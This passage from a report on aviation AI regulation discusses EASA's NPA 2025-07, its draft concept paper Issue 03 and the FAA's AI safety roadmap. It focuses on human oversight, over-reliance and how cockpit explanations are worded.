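EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA wrote it in response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and specifically mention the danger of relying too much on a system's output. A survey showing that pilots like an explanation would not be evidence of whether they rely too much on the system.

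The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system can be and would not allow certified systems to keep learning in service. The ban on learning also matters for explanations, because if the turbulence system changed its own behaviour between flights, a message that had passed the replay test might later be false. With controlled updates, the company can repeat the test for each new version.

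The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It also considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Giving the crew a good message would not be enough to meet this standard. A planner such as Mallard might meet it with its decision records, but a neural network with an explanation added afterwards probably would not.

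The proposal is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA must also link the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation through a second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said was due in 2026. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations it intends to amend, including those for aircrew, controllers' licences and air traffic services.

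Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, goes further than the NPA but has less legal weight. It is draft guidance, and EASA still called it a proposed issue in September. Besides covering Level 3, the draft adds reinforcement learning, which some of the air traffic control agents use, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. Because the draft is separate from the 2024 paper and the NPA, citations of an objective such as EXP-17 should also name the document it comes from.

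*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes how a person could oversee a Level 3 system remotely and step in only when it raises an alert. Like the crew of the China Airlines 747, that person would take over without having followed how the problem developed. The alert would therefore have to include the current problem and what the system had already tried.

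The draft also provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real traffic to collect data before anyone relies on it. This could help with rare errors, because engineers could compare thousands of the system's stated reasons with what really happened and find faults that nobody thought to plant in a simulator. They would still need simulator trials to find out whether crews notice those faults.

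The draft also covers large language models, with strict limits on how critical their task can be. EASA evidently reads the AI Act less strictly than Kirwan, who wrote a year before the draft that the Act ruled these models out of safety-critical systems.

### The FAA's approach

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA plans to work within existing aviation safety rules as far as possible and to begin with lower-risk uses. Like EASA, it separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and it lacks the numbered objectives for explanations that EASA has set.

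An American manufacturer of a large aeroplane has to satisfy 25.1302, and the FAA can add special conditions if the design has a novel feature that existing rules don't adequately cover. The FAA could use a special condition to require evidence that crews can recognise when the automation gives a false reason, but 25.1302 itself doesn't require this.

The roadmap also advises against personifying AI. The FAA wants people to treat it as a tool, so that responsibility clearly stays with humans. Pritchett agrees about responsibility but wants automation to behave more like a teammate. The two positions are compatible in practice, because equipment can announce its next action and its limits without anyone treating it as a colleague, but they could conflict over wording. "I'm slowing down because I'm worried about turbulence" suggests a judgement that the software may never have made, while "Turbulence: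 slowing to Mach 0.76" gives the crew the same information without implying that judgement.
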